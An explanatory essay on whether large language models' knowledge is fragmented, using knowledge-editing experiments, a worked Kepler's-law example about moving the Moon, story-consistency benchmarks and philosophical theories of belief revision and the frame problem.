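# Whether large language models' knowledge is fragmented, and why a change in one fact fails to reach related facts

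## What would it mean for a language model's knowledge to be fragmented?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Because the models learn from an enormous amount of writing, they can answer questions about geography or chemistry, and people say that they know things. But after one fact is changed, a model may give the new fact when asked about it and still give the old answer to a question that depends on it. One simple test is to move the Moon in a story and ask how long a month then lasts. Researchers often describe such failures by calling the model's knowledge fragmented, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Philosophers also use the word for people. *Seeing and believing* describes human beings as having "a number of distinct, compartmentalized systems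 of belief", with different systems driving behaviour in different contexts.

### How a model gets from text to an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes some text, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For the context "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks a token, adds it to the context and runs again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

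A model's weights are the numbers that turn a context into probabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. For the model to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" correctly, its weights must somehow encode the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. Engineers don't type that fact in, and there is no table where they could look it up or correct it.

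The prompt is the text that a user gives the model after training. Reading it does not change the weights, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A model can therefore draw on both the knowledge stored in its weights and what the prompt states, and the two can conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asserting that the capital of France is London, and cites earlier research in which models often stuck to the memorised answer.

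One run of the model, from context to next-token probabilities, is a forward pass. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step that each layer takes as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l. The term a(l) comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m(l) comes from its feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector at a time and, according to Meng and colleagues, supplies much of what the model remembers about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final token's vector. Each layer passes its output only to later layers, so within a single pass an early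 layer cannot use information that first appears in a late one.

It can come back through the text, though. Each token the model writes joins the context for the next pass, so a model that first writes "the Tower is in Rome" has that sentence as part of its input when it predicts what follows. Written reasoning (also called chain of thought) helps in this way, by splitting a two-step question into two one-step questions.

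### Two ways to move the Eiffel Tower

Suppose that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. Most readers will say that it is in Italy and near the Tiber, without noticing that they inferred either fact.

The changed fact, that the Tower is in Rome, is the premise. The Tower's country and river are dependent facts, which must change if the premise changes and everything else relevant stays the same. Propagation is the updating of dependent facts after the premise has changed. To conclude that the Tower is in Italy, a model has to combine the new fact that the Tower is in Rome with the old fact that Rome is in Italy. A question that requires a chain of two or more facts is called a multi-hop question. Many facts should not change, including the Tower's height and the location of the Colosseum. It is less clear whether the Champ de Mars, the park at the Tower's foot, should move too. The instructions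 for human raters in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) accept as consistent a passage in which the park has moved to Rome with the Tower.

There are two ways to give a model the new premise. The easy one is to state it in the prompt. This leaves everything the weights encode about Paris unchanged, so the premise has to override that information throughout the conversation. In the next conversation, the model will again place the Eiffel Tower in France.

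The other way is to change the weights, either by training the model further on text that contains the new fact (finetuning) or by directly changing selected weights (knowledge editing). The Eiffel Tower example comes from knowledge editing. On their project's website, Meng and colleagues describe a small change to the weights of GPT-J, an early open model, that places the Tower in Rome. They wanted to distinguish knowing a fact from merely saying a sentence, and proposed two marks of knowing. The change should carry over to other wordings and contexts, and it should not affect other facts (the model should not place other tourist attractions in Rome as well). They report that the edit carried over. Given a prompt about travelling from Berlin, the model treated the Tower as being in Rome, and when asked for nearby sights, it suggested Roman ones.

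*But is it really in Rome?*, a blog post that reports tests mostly on the older GPT-2, found that the edited model behaved as if there had been no edit when the prompt left out the Tower's name. The model began to talk about the Colosseum when the prompt started from Rome, and it still placed the Tower in Paris when the prompt started from Paris.

Conclusions about fragmentation depend on whether the model gets new information in its prompt or through a change to its weights. *New News* (2025) and *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) both report that models did better with new information in the prompt than with the same kind of information after finetuning. So when an edit to a model's weights fails to reach related facts, that is poor evidence about what the same model would do with a plain statement in the prompt.

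### One wrong answer, three explanations

What has gone wrong in an edited model that answers "Italy" to the question about the country but "the Seine" to the question about the river?

The cause may be separate storage. The weights would then link the Tower directly to the Seine, since so many texts mention the two together, and the edit would have changed the Tower's city without changing that link. Or perhaps the weights hold both facts the answer needs, that the Tower is in Rome and that the Tiber is in Rome, and the model fails to combine them. Or the model may have no single world model, meaning one internal representation of how things are that it uses to answer many different questions. A question about countries would then bring up Rome, while a question about rivers would bring up Paris, with its bridges and boat trips.

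People use "fragmented" for all three, and it is easy to slide from one to another. They come apart, however.

Storing facts separately can be harmless if the model reliably combines them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku when researchers asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The model first activated features (internal patterns that stand for a concept) for Dallas being in Texas, then connected them to a separate concept for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. So the model was combining two separate facts. It could do the same for the Eiffel Tower. If the weights store the Tower's city in one place and that city's country in another, and the model reliably goes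 from one to the other, then changing the city from Paris to Rome also changes the country to Italy. But if the weights also held "the Eiffel Tower is in France" as a separate fact, somebody would have to find and change that too.

A model can fail to combine two facts even when it stores them together. Suppose a single layer holds both the Tower's city and Rome's country. The layer receives the Tower's vector and adds Rome to it, but the vector has then left the only layer that could have supplied Italy, so the pass ends without an answer. If the model then replies that it is unsure of the country, its answers are still consistent with each other. It places the Tower in one city but cannot get from there to the country in a single pass. If it writes "Rome" first, the next pass starts with Rome in the text and reaches Italy.

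A model might also combine facts smoothly without having a single world model. Suppose that prompts in the style of a travel guide produce a Tower in Rome, in Italy, by the Tiber, and prompts in the style of a history book produce a Tower in Paris, in France, by the Seine. City, country and river agree within each picture, but the model has no single answer to where the Tower stands. The same weights could produce both pictures, depending on the style of the prompt. Training can leave a model in something like this state. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes how the same weights can hold contradictory facts, so that different prompts draw out different ones. Its experiments create this condition on purpose by finetuning models on invented biographies that conflict, for example about where a person went to university. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* treats this condition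 as normal for language models and calls their picture of the world "a bunch of fragments", though others dispute this view.

### What kind of observation bears on each claim

To find out about separate storage, somebody has to interfere with the model's insides. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, did this for single facts in several question formats, such as the official language of a country as an open question, as a multiple-choice question and as a statement to verify. For each fact in each format they searched for a small set of components that the answer depended on, and switched it off. In one model, OLMo-2-7B, this cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent. The same fact in other formats, and other facts in the same format, changed by 8 percent at most. That is what separate storage looks like from the inside: disable one thing and its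 neighbour survives. The search did favour components with exactly this property, so the result establishes that separable parts exist, and leaves open how much else the formats share. (Multiple-choice and verification questions overlapped with the rest more than open questions did.)

The same paper shows that separate stores can still work together. Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on which country a landmark is in. When they switched off the components belonging to a different format from the one they were testing, accuracy fell by at most 8 percent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 percent for answers after written reasoning. The written reasoning evidently drew on those other stores.

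A test of whether a model can combine facts must first establish that it knows each one separately, because otherwise a wrong answer may simply reflect ignorance. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates encoding a single fact from knowing it. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but, without written reasoning, could not recall 25 to 33 percent. Written reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The study tests recall of single facts rather than their combination, but the same precaution applies to both. If a model can combine facts correctly only when allowed to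 write out its steps, it probably already had the separate facts.

*EpiK-Eval* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can combine facts they learned separately. One copy of a model was trained on short whole stories, and another on the same stories split into single sentences, each a separate training text. Both were then asked questions that needed several sentences to answer, such as how many times Tom went fishing. The copies trained on single sentences did much worse, mostly because they failed to recall the story correctly. When they did recall it correctly, they reasoned about it as well as the others. These models were small, with a few billion weights at most, so their scores shouldn't be taken to describe current models. The design is still good because both copies receive the same facts and differ only in whether the facts arrive together.

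To find out whether a language model has a single world model, a tester asks many questions about the same state of affairs and checks whether the answers fit together. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) notes, the tester doesn't need to know which answers are true. If a model puts the Eiffel Tower both in Rome and beside the Seine, its answers are incoherent wherever the tower really is. A steady answer to one question is rather weak evidence of a single world model. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, added misleading context, and saw accuracy fall to 33.8 percent. In their further tests, correct answers held up better when the model also answered well on neighbouring facts. Under pressure from other (simulated) speakers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 percent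 for the facts whose neighbours it knew best and by 28.8 percent for those whose neighbours it knew worst.

The best evidence against fragmentation comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief about each case as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. A model with separate beliefs for betting and for stating probabilities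 could not have produced the result seen in the most capable models.

Each of those numbers covers a single yes-or-no question, but a model could answer two questions consistently and still give answers that conflict. For example, it could always place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and always say that the river beside it is the Seine. Answers can also agree even if the model stores them separately, because separate stores that learned from the same accurate texts will agree until someone changes something. Changing a premise is therefore a better test than asking any number of questions about the world as it is.

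## If a story moves the Moon, how long should the month be?

Some premises have consequences that anyone can calculate. Put the Moon at half its real distance from the Earth, about 192,000 kilometres instead of 384,000, and school physics gives a new length for the month that is nowhere near the old one. An updated answer and an old answer are therefore easy to tell apart. It is harder to say what an old answer means, above all when the premise comes inside a story. (The Moon question serves as a worked example. No model's answers stand behind it.)

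### From distance to days

Kepler's third law, in the form Newton gave it, relates the time T that two bodies take to orbit each other to their average distance a and their combined mass M:

T² = 4π²a³ / (GM)

G is the gravitational constant. If the masses stay the same, T varies as a to the power 3/2. The Moon now takes 27.3 days to go round the Earth, so at half the distance it would take

27.3 × (1/2)^(3/2) = 27.3 × 0.354 = 9.7 days

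and at twice the distance 27.3 × 2.83, or about 77 days. It's tempting to think that half the distance means half the time, 13.7 days. That would be right if the Moon kept its speed, but a nearer Moon also moves faster, by a factor of about 1.41.

The cycle of phases takes a little longer than the orbit. While the Moon goes round once, the Earth moves on around the Sun, and the Moon needs about two more days to line up with the Sun again. If Y is the length of the year, the time S from one full moon to the next follows from

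1/S = 1/T − 1/Y

For the real Moon this gives 29.5 days. At half the distance, 1/S = 1/9.66 − 1/365.25 = 0.1035 − 0.0027 = 0.1008, so S is 9.9 days. At twice the distance, 1/S = 0.01294 − 0.00274 = 0.01020, so S is 98 days.

| Distance from the Earth | Orbit (days) | Full moon to full moon (days) | Orbit if time simply followed distance (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 9.7 | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| three quarters | 17.7 | 18.7 | 20.5 |
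| as now | 27.3 | 29.5 | 27.3 |
| one and a half times | 50.2 | 58.2 | 41.0 |
| twice | 77 | 98 | 54.6 |

The bottom row is a rough estimate because the formula ignores the Sun, whose pull would disturb the orbit a good deal if the Moon were twice as far away.

The Moon could also be closer without changing the length of the month. Halving the distance cuts a³ to one eighth, so if the combined mass also falls to one eighth, T stays at 27.3 days. Nearly all of the lost mass would have to come from the Earth, which is about 81 times as heavy as the Moon. If its density stayed the same, the Earth would be half as wide, and people on it would weigh half as much. Nobody would guess this from one sentence about a nearer Moon. Still, a 27.3-day month contradicts the premise only if we specify that the masses stay fixed, and there are competing theories about what to hold fixed.

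### Which month?

"Month" can mean the Moon's orbital period, the cycle of its phases or the calendar month, which is a convention. January would still have 31 days if the Moon disappeared, unless people reformed the calendar. So a model's answer of about thirty days, wherever the Moon is, may be correct for calendar months. The answer also depends on when the Moon moved. If it moved last week, the islanders in the story still have their old printed calendar. If it was always that near, they may never have had a thirty-day month, since calendar months were originally based on the phases.

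*The Elements of Item Response Theory and its Framework* (2012), a study of astronomy students' misconceptions, lists the beliefs that a lunar month lasts exactly 28 days and that the Moon stays at a fixed distance from the Earth. A model that answers "28" for the real Moon has probably picked up a common mistake from human writing.

Vague questions about time can produce strange answers even when no premise has changed. The forum post *was barack obama still serving as president in december* reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered yes when asked for a one-word reply on whether Obama was still president "in December", with no year given. It also answered yes when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. Each answer is true of some December, and a one-word reply leaves no room for a clarifying question. "How long is a month?" is ambiguous in the same way,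 and a tester who demands a bare number will not learn which month the answer refers to.

### What an unchanged answer could mean

Suppose a draft novel puts the Moon 192,000 kilometres from Earth on page two. Page ten breaks off at "From one full moon to the next the islanders counted", and a language model continues with "twenty-nine days".

Perhaps the model had the distance in its prompt and Kepler's law in its weights, but did not apply the law to the distance. This is the failure of propagation the tester is looking for.

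A model that didn't know the law well enough to use it would write the same thing. Bad arithmetic is a less likely explanation, because a slip tends to produce a number other than 29, such as 13.7 days, or 77 from scaling in the wrong direction.

The model may also have treated the distance as a mistake. If a text puts the Moon 239,000 kilometres away, its writer has most likely confused kilometres with miles, and a sensible reader would still assume the usual month. A character who gives the figure may be misinformed. *Task Matters* (2025) offers some support for this reading, since a Moon at half its distance is not very plausible. In tasks that called for a model's own knowledge, models relied more on that knowledge when the conflicting passage was less plausible.

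Alternatively, the model may have written what a novelist would write. Many novelists would bring the Moon closer for the view without thinking about its orbit, and a program that predicts human prose well will reproduce such oversights.

This last excuse conflicts with a convention of fiction, that whatever the author has not changed stays as it is. *Assessing Language Models’ Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) illustrates the convention with Harry Potter, whose world adds magic but keeps education, love and friendship. By that convention, Kepler's law holds on the islands, and the islanders should count about ten days in a month. But the convention describes what careful readers expect rather than what most authors do.

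### A prompt as a condition on possible worlds

The essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives a general account of such cases. It treats a language model as having learned a probability distribution over ways the world might be, and a prompt as a condition that narrows it. In its example, a prompt introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid struck. A powerful model would favour the most likely worlds in which such a broadcast exists, and would allow for how society had changed by then and how long before the impact communications would fail. On this account, a good enough model should shorten the month without being told to, because the month is shorter in the most likely worlds with a nearer Moon.

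That conclusion depends on what the model takes the prompt to be evidence of. In symbols, the probability of a continuation is a sum over the situations that could have produced the prompt:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(situation | prompt) × P(continuation | situation, prompt)

A story that moves the Moon might come from a novelist who worked out the orbit, a novelist who didn't bother, or a misprint. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 20, 70 and 10 percent respectively. If the month keeps its usual length in the last two cases, a perfect predictor that knows physics perfectly will still give the usual length 80 percent of the time.

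Critics of the possible-worlds picture argue more broadly that every text in a model's training data, including fiction, comes from our world. So, they say, when a prompt purports to come from a safer or later world, the model predicts what people here would imagine such a text to be like. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2023), makes the underlying point that when we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human text.

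I find no reason in this objection to expect a wrong month everywhere, though.

Physicists in our world can calculate the period of a nearer Moon, and they write such calculations down, so "9.9 days" is also the most likely continuation of text that looks like an exam solution, though perhaps not of text that looks like a romance. The critics' argument is stronger where nobody knows the answer. It also applies less directly to assistants such as ChatGPT, because their makers train them further to give answers that people find helpful. Someone who asks an assistant a direct question wants the answer that is true under the premise, though a request for a story is still somewhat ambiguous.

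Testers have run into this ambiguity before. In one early set of trials, they gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, short scenes to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." The testers marked this as a failure, since grape juice isn't poisonous. But the cold and the sniffing read like the build-up to a poisoning, and a thriller writer might well have continued the same way. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a passage on the writer Gwern's website, complained that the testers described surreal situations and then penalised the model for continuing them surreally. In another scene, somebody was trying to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and the testers objected that nobody in a restaurant asks a neighbour to share a spoon.

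A similar dispute arose over a story described in the post *on board vision hollow words and the end of the world*. ChatGPT wrote the story, in which a goose tries and fails to prevent the end of the world. All life perishes, yet the last paragraph says that those who heard the goose's story will always remember him. One reply was that fables end by addressing the audience, who are outside the story and still alive. In another reply, a reader had told the model that the last paragraph contained a continuity error and asked what it was, and the model identified it correctly. The model could therefore find the contradiction when directed to the paragraph, but this doesn't explain why it wrote the sentence.

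### How well do models keep their stories straight?

Some mistakes have no charitable explanation. Gordon (2022), in *anecdotes in lm coherence*, described working with GPT-3 at a company that used language models to write fiction. Gordon repeatedly told the model that a friend called Sally was a man, but it still called Sally "she" with a probability of practically 100 percent. In another scene Sally had no arms, but after three other friends waved to the narrator, the model wrote that Sally waved too. Gordon attributed these mistakes to simple habits (a female pronoun after "Sally", one more wave after three waves) that compete with whatever picture of the scene the model has. The second mistake was also partly chance, because the program happened to pick "waved" when it had a probability of only 35 percent.

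Three years earlier, *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) had turned the problem into a task. Crowdworkers wrote a contrary version of the second sentence in very short stories, and other workers rewrote the endings to fit with as few changes as possible. Models then had to rewrite the endings in the same way. The study concluded that the language models of the time relied mostly on common patterns in language and did not follow each story's causal chain.

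Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models detect when a changed fact hasn't been carried through a story. They had a model split a story into three acts, pick out a fact from the first, such as Watson's wound being in his left arm, and rewrite the whole story with the wound in his left knee. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so the wound moved partway through the story. After human checks they kept 207 such stories and added 207 unaltered originals, with an average length of about 730 words. Guessing would score 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76, the same as a group of English undergraduates who judged a sample of 50, while OpenAI's o1 scored 71 and GPT-4o 64. On stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model scored 61. Letting o1 reason at greater length didn't help (its score went from 71 to 69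 percent).

The same researchers asked models to retell fairy tales in a modern setting, and the models failed in a way similar to the Moon test. Characters in a fairy tale accept a horse that talks to its owner. In some retellings the horse still talked and nobody was surprised, so the models had changed the setting without changing the reactions that depend on it. An automatic detector found continuity errors in 14 percent of the originals and in 27 to 53 percent of the retellings, depending on the model. The detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check, which had been wrong about a quarter of the time on the main test, so the difference between originals and retellings is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

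Later models contradict themselves much less. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker searched each story for conflicting passages and had to quote both. GPT-5 with reasoning produced 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every eleven stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 0.31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 0.52, and the weaker MiniMax-M1 produced 3.4. Errors in factual details and the timeline were the most common. Longer stories contained more errors in total, but not necessarily more per page. *ConWriter* (2026) still found strong models drifting in long stories, but some of them had a lower rate of errors in stories four times as long.

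These low rates are weaker evidence about propagation than they seem. The checker looks for passages that contradict each other, but "The Moon hung at half its old distance" and "twenty-nine days to the next full moon" conflict only if the reader applies Kepler's law, and a checker could easily miss that. A model could therefore get a low rate by remembering what it wrote, without working out the consequences.

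A model's internal activity may also reflect a conflict that its answers don't show. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pairs of almost identical stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. In one pair, for example, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but in one she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and in the other she doesn't care what she eats. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models at the end of the cheeseburger sentence or its equivalent. The classifier distinguished incoherent from coherent stories with 80 to 96 percent accuracy. Yet when the models rated the stories for coherence on a seven-point scale, four of the six gave the two kinds average ratings less than a point apart.

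The classifier may have detected surprise more than contradiction. In a third version of the story, a friend has merely misheard that Mary is a vegetarian, which makes the cheeseburger unexpected but possible. Classifiers could barely distinguish this version from the incoherent one (41 to 64 percent, where chance is 50). The models were also more sensitive to clashes with general knowledge, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than to clashes with a character's established traits. Human reading times showed no such difference. If larger models share this bias, a fact that exists only in the story, such as a nearer Moon, is at a disadvantage against knowledge already stored in the weights. The six models were small or mid-sized by current standards, and outsiders can't run the same analysis on closed models.

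### A better version of the test

To find out why a model keeps the old month, a tester has to ask more than one question. The first should have no story in it: "Suppose the Moon's average distance from the Earth were half what it is now, with both masses unchanged. How many days would pass from one full moon to the next?" This wording specifies which kind of month is meant without using the word, and it rules out a change in mass. The story version should have the narrator state the same facts, then stop just before the number of days.

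The wording of a false claim affects how readily a model goes along with it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* put 3,462 false claims into 19 wordings and measured how often 16 models went along with them. Models did so more often than average when the claim was a supposition ("Suppose London is the capital of France") or a command to remember something, and less often when it was hedged or reported as somebody's belief ("My brother believes..."). A character's remark that the Moon is 192,000 kilometres away is a report of belief, so a model has some reason to doubt it. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models also tended to go along less often, so a stronger model could do worse on the story version because it is better at spotting false statements.

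Before any of this, the tester should check what the model knows. The same study kept a false claim in its analysis only if the model had first answered correctly without it. For the Moon, that means asking for the real distance, the real cycle of phases and Kepler's third law. The tester should also ask the model to apply the law to a case with no familiar answer. For example, if an invented moon circles an invented planet in 40 days, a second light moon at half the distance takes 14.1 days. If the model gets this right but the story about the real Moon wrong, it can do the arithmetic, and the remembered 29.5 days is a likely source of the error.

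The comparison is imperfect because invented material can be harder in itself. *MemoReason* (2026) compared reasoning tasks about real things with the same tasks about fictitious ones. When the answer had to come from the text and differed between the versions, all nine models did worse on the fictitious version, six of them significantly. A wrong answer about the invented moon is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems.

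Testing several distances is better than testing one, because a model could have seen the figure for a halved distance but is unlikely to have memorised the whole curve. Answers of 13.7, 20.5 and 41 days for the orbit would show that the model connects distance with time but wrongly treats them as proportional. Very small shifts are no use, since the real Moon's distance already varies by several percent either way over each orbit. Larger shifts make the premise less plausible, so if the model updates the month at three quarters of the distance but reverts to 29.5 days at half, it may be treating the more extreme figure as a mistake.

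Some versions of the prompt should change the Moon in a way that doesn't affect the length of the month. If the story makes the Moon half as bright, full moons still come every 29.5 days. A model that shortens the month here as well is reacting to the words "Moon" and "half". *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) found that much of the apparent success of earlier models on counterfactual sentences came from such word cues, so the wording should match across versions as closely as possible.

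Asking a different question that depends on the same fact is a stronger check than rewording the original question. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes whatever the phrasing or language of the prompt, but often gave inconsistent results across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. For a Moon at half its present distance, a tester could ask how many full moons there would be in a year (about 37, instead of 12 or 13) or how wide the Moon would look (twice as wide as now). The width can be worked out without any law of orbits, so a model that gets the width right and the month wrong has taken in the premise.

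Each prompt should be run many times, because a single reply may be a chance result, as with the 35 percent figure for Sally's wave. It should also be run with and without written reasoning, to distinguish missing facts from a failure to combine them. Numerical answers are easy to score, but when another model judges free text, the choice of judge can change the result. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured data into prose. The judge that agreed best with human raters scored the false inputs only 0.05 points below the true ones on a five-point scale, while another judge found a gap three to four times as large.

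If the model writes "twenty-nine days" in the story, the most useful follow-up may be to ask how long the phases would really take on the islands. If it still answers 29 days, writing a story did not cause the error. If it answers 9.9, it could do the physics but left it out of the story. The tester can then run the story again with an added opening sentence saying that the author has checked the astronomy. That sentence contains no information about orbits, so if the islanders now count ten days, the model was predicting a careless author the first time.

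## Which other facts ought to change when one fact changes, and do people manage it?

If the Moon were closer to Earth, we could use Kepler's law to calculate the new length of the month. Most facts aren't connected by a law like this. To grade a model's answers after changing a fact, we must first work out which other answers should change. Philosophers have debated how to do this for decades and haven't agreed on a method.

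### Three beliefs and a piece of news

Suppose a woman believes that Barack Obama is American, that Justin Trudeau is Canadian, and that neither man has a second nationality. A reliable source then tells her that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) use this news in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* to show that a new fact may not determine which old beliefs should change. The woman can't accept the news and keep all three beliefs. She could become consistent again by dropping any one, any two or all three of them, and she can't choose among these seven options by logic alone.

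The philosopher W. V. Quine pictured beliefs as a web. We easily give up beliefs at the edge, such as what the weather is doing, but we give up those near the centre, such as arithmetic, only under great pressure, though any belief could be revised. The woman's belief about second nationalities is probably nearest the edge, since she may never have thought about it, so she might conclude that one of the men has another passport. She can use this picture to decide where to start looking, but not to measure how far a belief is from the edge.

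In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson put the problem into mathematical form, in a theory that takes its name, AGM, from their initials. Call the set of everything the woman believes K, counting every logical consequence of her beliefs as a belief too, and call the news p. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the standard way to reach the revised set, K ∗ p, has two steps:

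K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

First she removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply not-p. Then she adds p and whatever follows from it. The revised set must contain p (success) and must not contradict itself unless p already does (consistency). She should give up no more than she has to (minimal change).

In her case, success requires her to believe the news, consistency rules out keeping all three old beliefs, and minimal change rules out dropping two when dropping one is enough. At least three candidate sets of beliefs remain. AGM lets her select the best of them and keep only the beliefs that the selected sets have in common. If giving up Obama's nationality seems exactly as good as giving up Trudeau's, and better than giving up the belief about second nationalities, she ends up believing that the men are both American or both Canadian, without believing either in particular. To compare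 the candidates, she needs a ranking of her beliefs, which logic alone doesn't provide. Gärdenfors proposed that beliefs with more explanatory power, such as laws of nature, should rank above single facts.

Even the basic requirements have critics. Under the success requirement, the woman must believe whatever she is told, even if it is too implausible to accept. Minimal change can restore beliefs that the new information doesn't support. In one of the encyclopedia's counterexamples, somebody reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under AGM's rules, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter.

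David Lewis instead asked what would be true if something else were true. On Lewis's account, "If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they would both be American" is true if both are American in the nearest possible worlds, which are the worlds most like ours in which the two are compatriots. Lewis's rules for resemblance, published in 1979, favour worlds that match our history exactly for as long as possible and then depart from it by a small break. Taken literally, they favour a world in which one of the men took out the other's nationality last month, which almost nobody asking the question has in mind. We could instead suppose that one of them was born in the other's country, but it is unclear which one. Hase and colleagues add that such cases are common. For example, it is unclear where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street.

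### Learning something and supposing it

The woman who learns that the two men were compatriots has to explain how a president of the United States and a Canadian prime minister could share a nationality. The most likely explanation is that one of them had dual citizenship. If she only supposes that they were compatriots, she has nothing to explain. She can imagine that Trudeau's parents lived in Vermont without changing what she believes about the real Trudeau.

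Which related facts should change can depend on whether someone supposes a fact is different or learns that it is. Someone who supposes that the Moon is half as far away should shorten the month. But someone who learns that the real Moon has always been that near should keep the month at 29.5 days, because people have counted the days, and start to doubt the accepted masses of the Earth and Moon.

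Knowledge editing blurs this distinction. Hase and colleagues point out that researchers typically give an editing method a bare sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. If the sentence is news, someone must have moved the tower from Seattle, but if it is a supposition, the tower may have stood in London from the start. A tester who marks the answers that fit one reading as wrong has chosen the other, perhaps without noticing.

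### The frame problem

A reasoner also has to know which facts stay the same. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to build artificial intelligence on formal logic, found this surprisingly hard to write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the difficulty with two rules: after someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves an object, it has the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden. They don't imply that it is still blue, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour.

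The obvious remedy is to add a rule for each thing that an action does not affect. With M kinds of action and N properties, that takes almost M × N rules, so 100 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 20,000. People seem to rely instead on a single default, that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express a default with an open-ended list of exceptions (somebody may move the object into a pot of paint), so researchers spent years devising logics in which a conclusion can be withdrawn when an exception turns up. According to the encyclopedia, this technical problem is more or less solved.

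Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for a wider problem that remains open, which Jerry Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it has to update its record of the world. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon in it, but the teapot and the room temperature have not changed. If the robot updates only the facts it set out to change, its record of where the spoon is will be wrong. If it rechecks every fact on record after each movement, it will never finish making the tea. To check only the relevant facts, it would need to know which ones those are, and that depends on whether it is making tea or cleaning the cupboard.

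If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should no longer place the tower beside the Seine, but it should still place the Louvre in Paris. An edit can therefore fail by missing related facts or by changing unrelated ones, and any method that reduces one of these errors risks increasing the other.

### Marking a model against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with knowledge editing, several of which concern how to decide what the correct answers are after an edit. For example, experts would disagree about what probability a model should assign to a newly discovered species being venomous once it learns that the species is a vertebrate, and a majority vote among annotators would hide that disagreement. The right answer also depends on the model's beliefs before the edit, which testers had not been checking. The edits that would test a method hardest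 have consequences that nobody can list. If the Moon were made of cheese, for instance, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

Other problems concern the model itself. If it has learned to imitate many writers, it may have no single set of beliefs, and it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Even a model with beliefs of its own has had little training in revising them, since the text it learns from stays fixed. Raising the probability of one answer is just more next-token training, and Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect that to produce a rational revision. Working out implications also takes effort. A person who notices something odd doesn't normally spend the rest of the day on its implications, and a model in the middle of a task shouldn't either.

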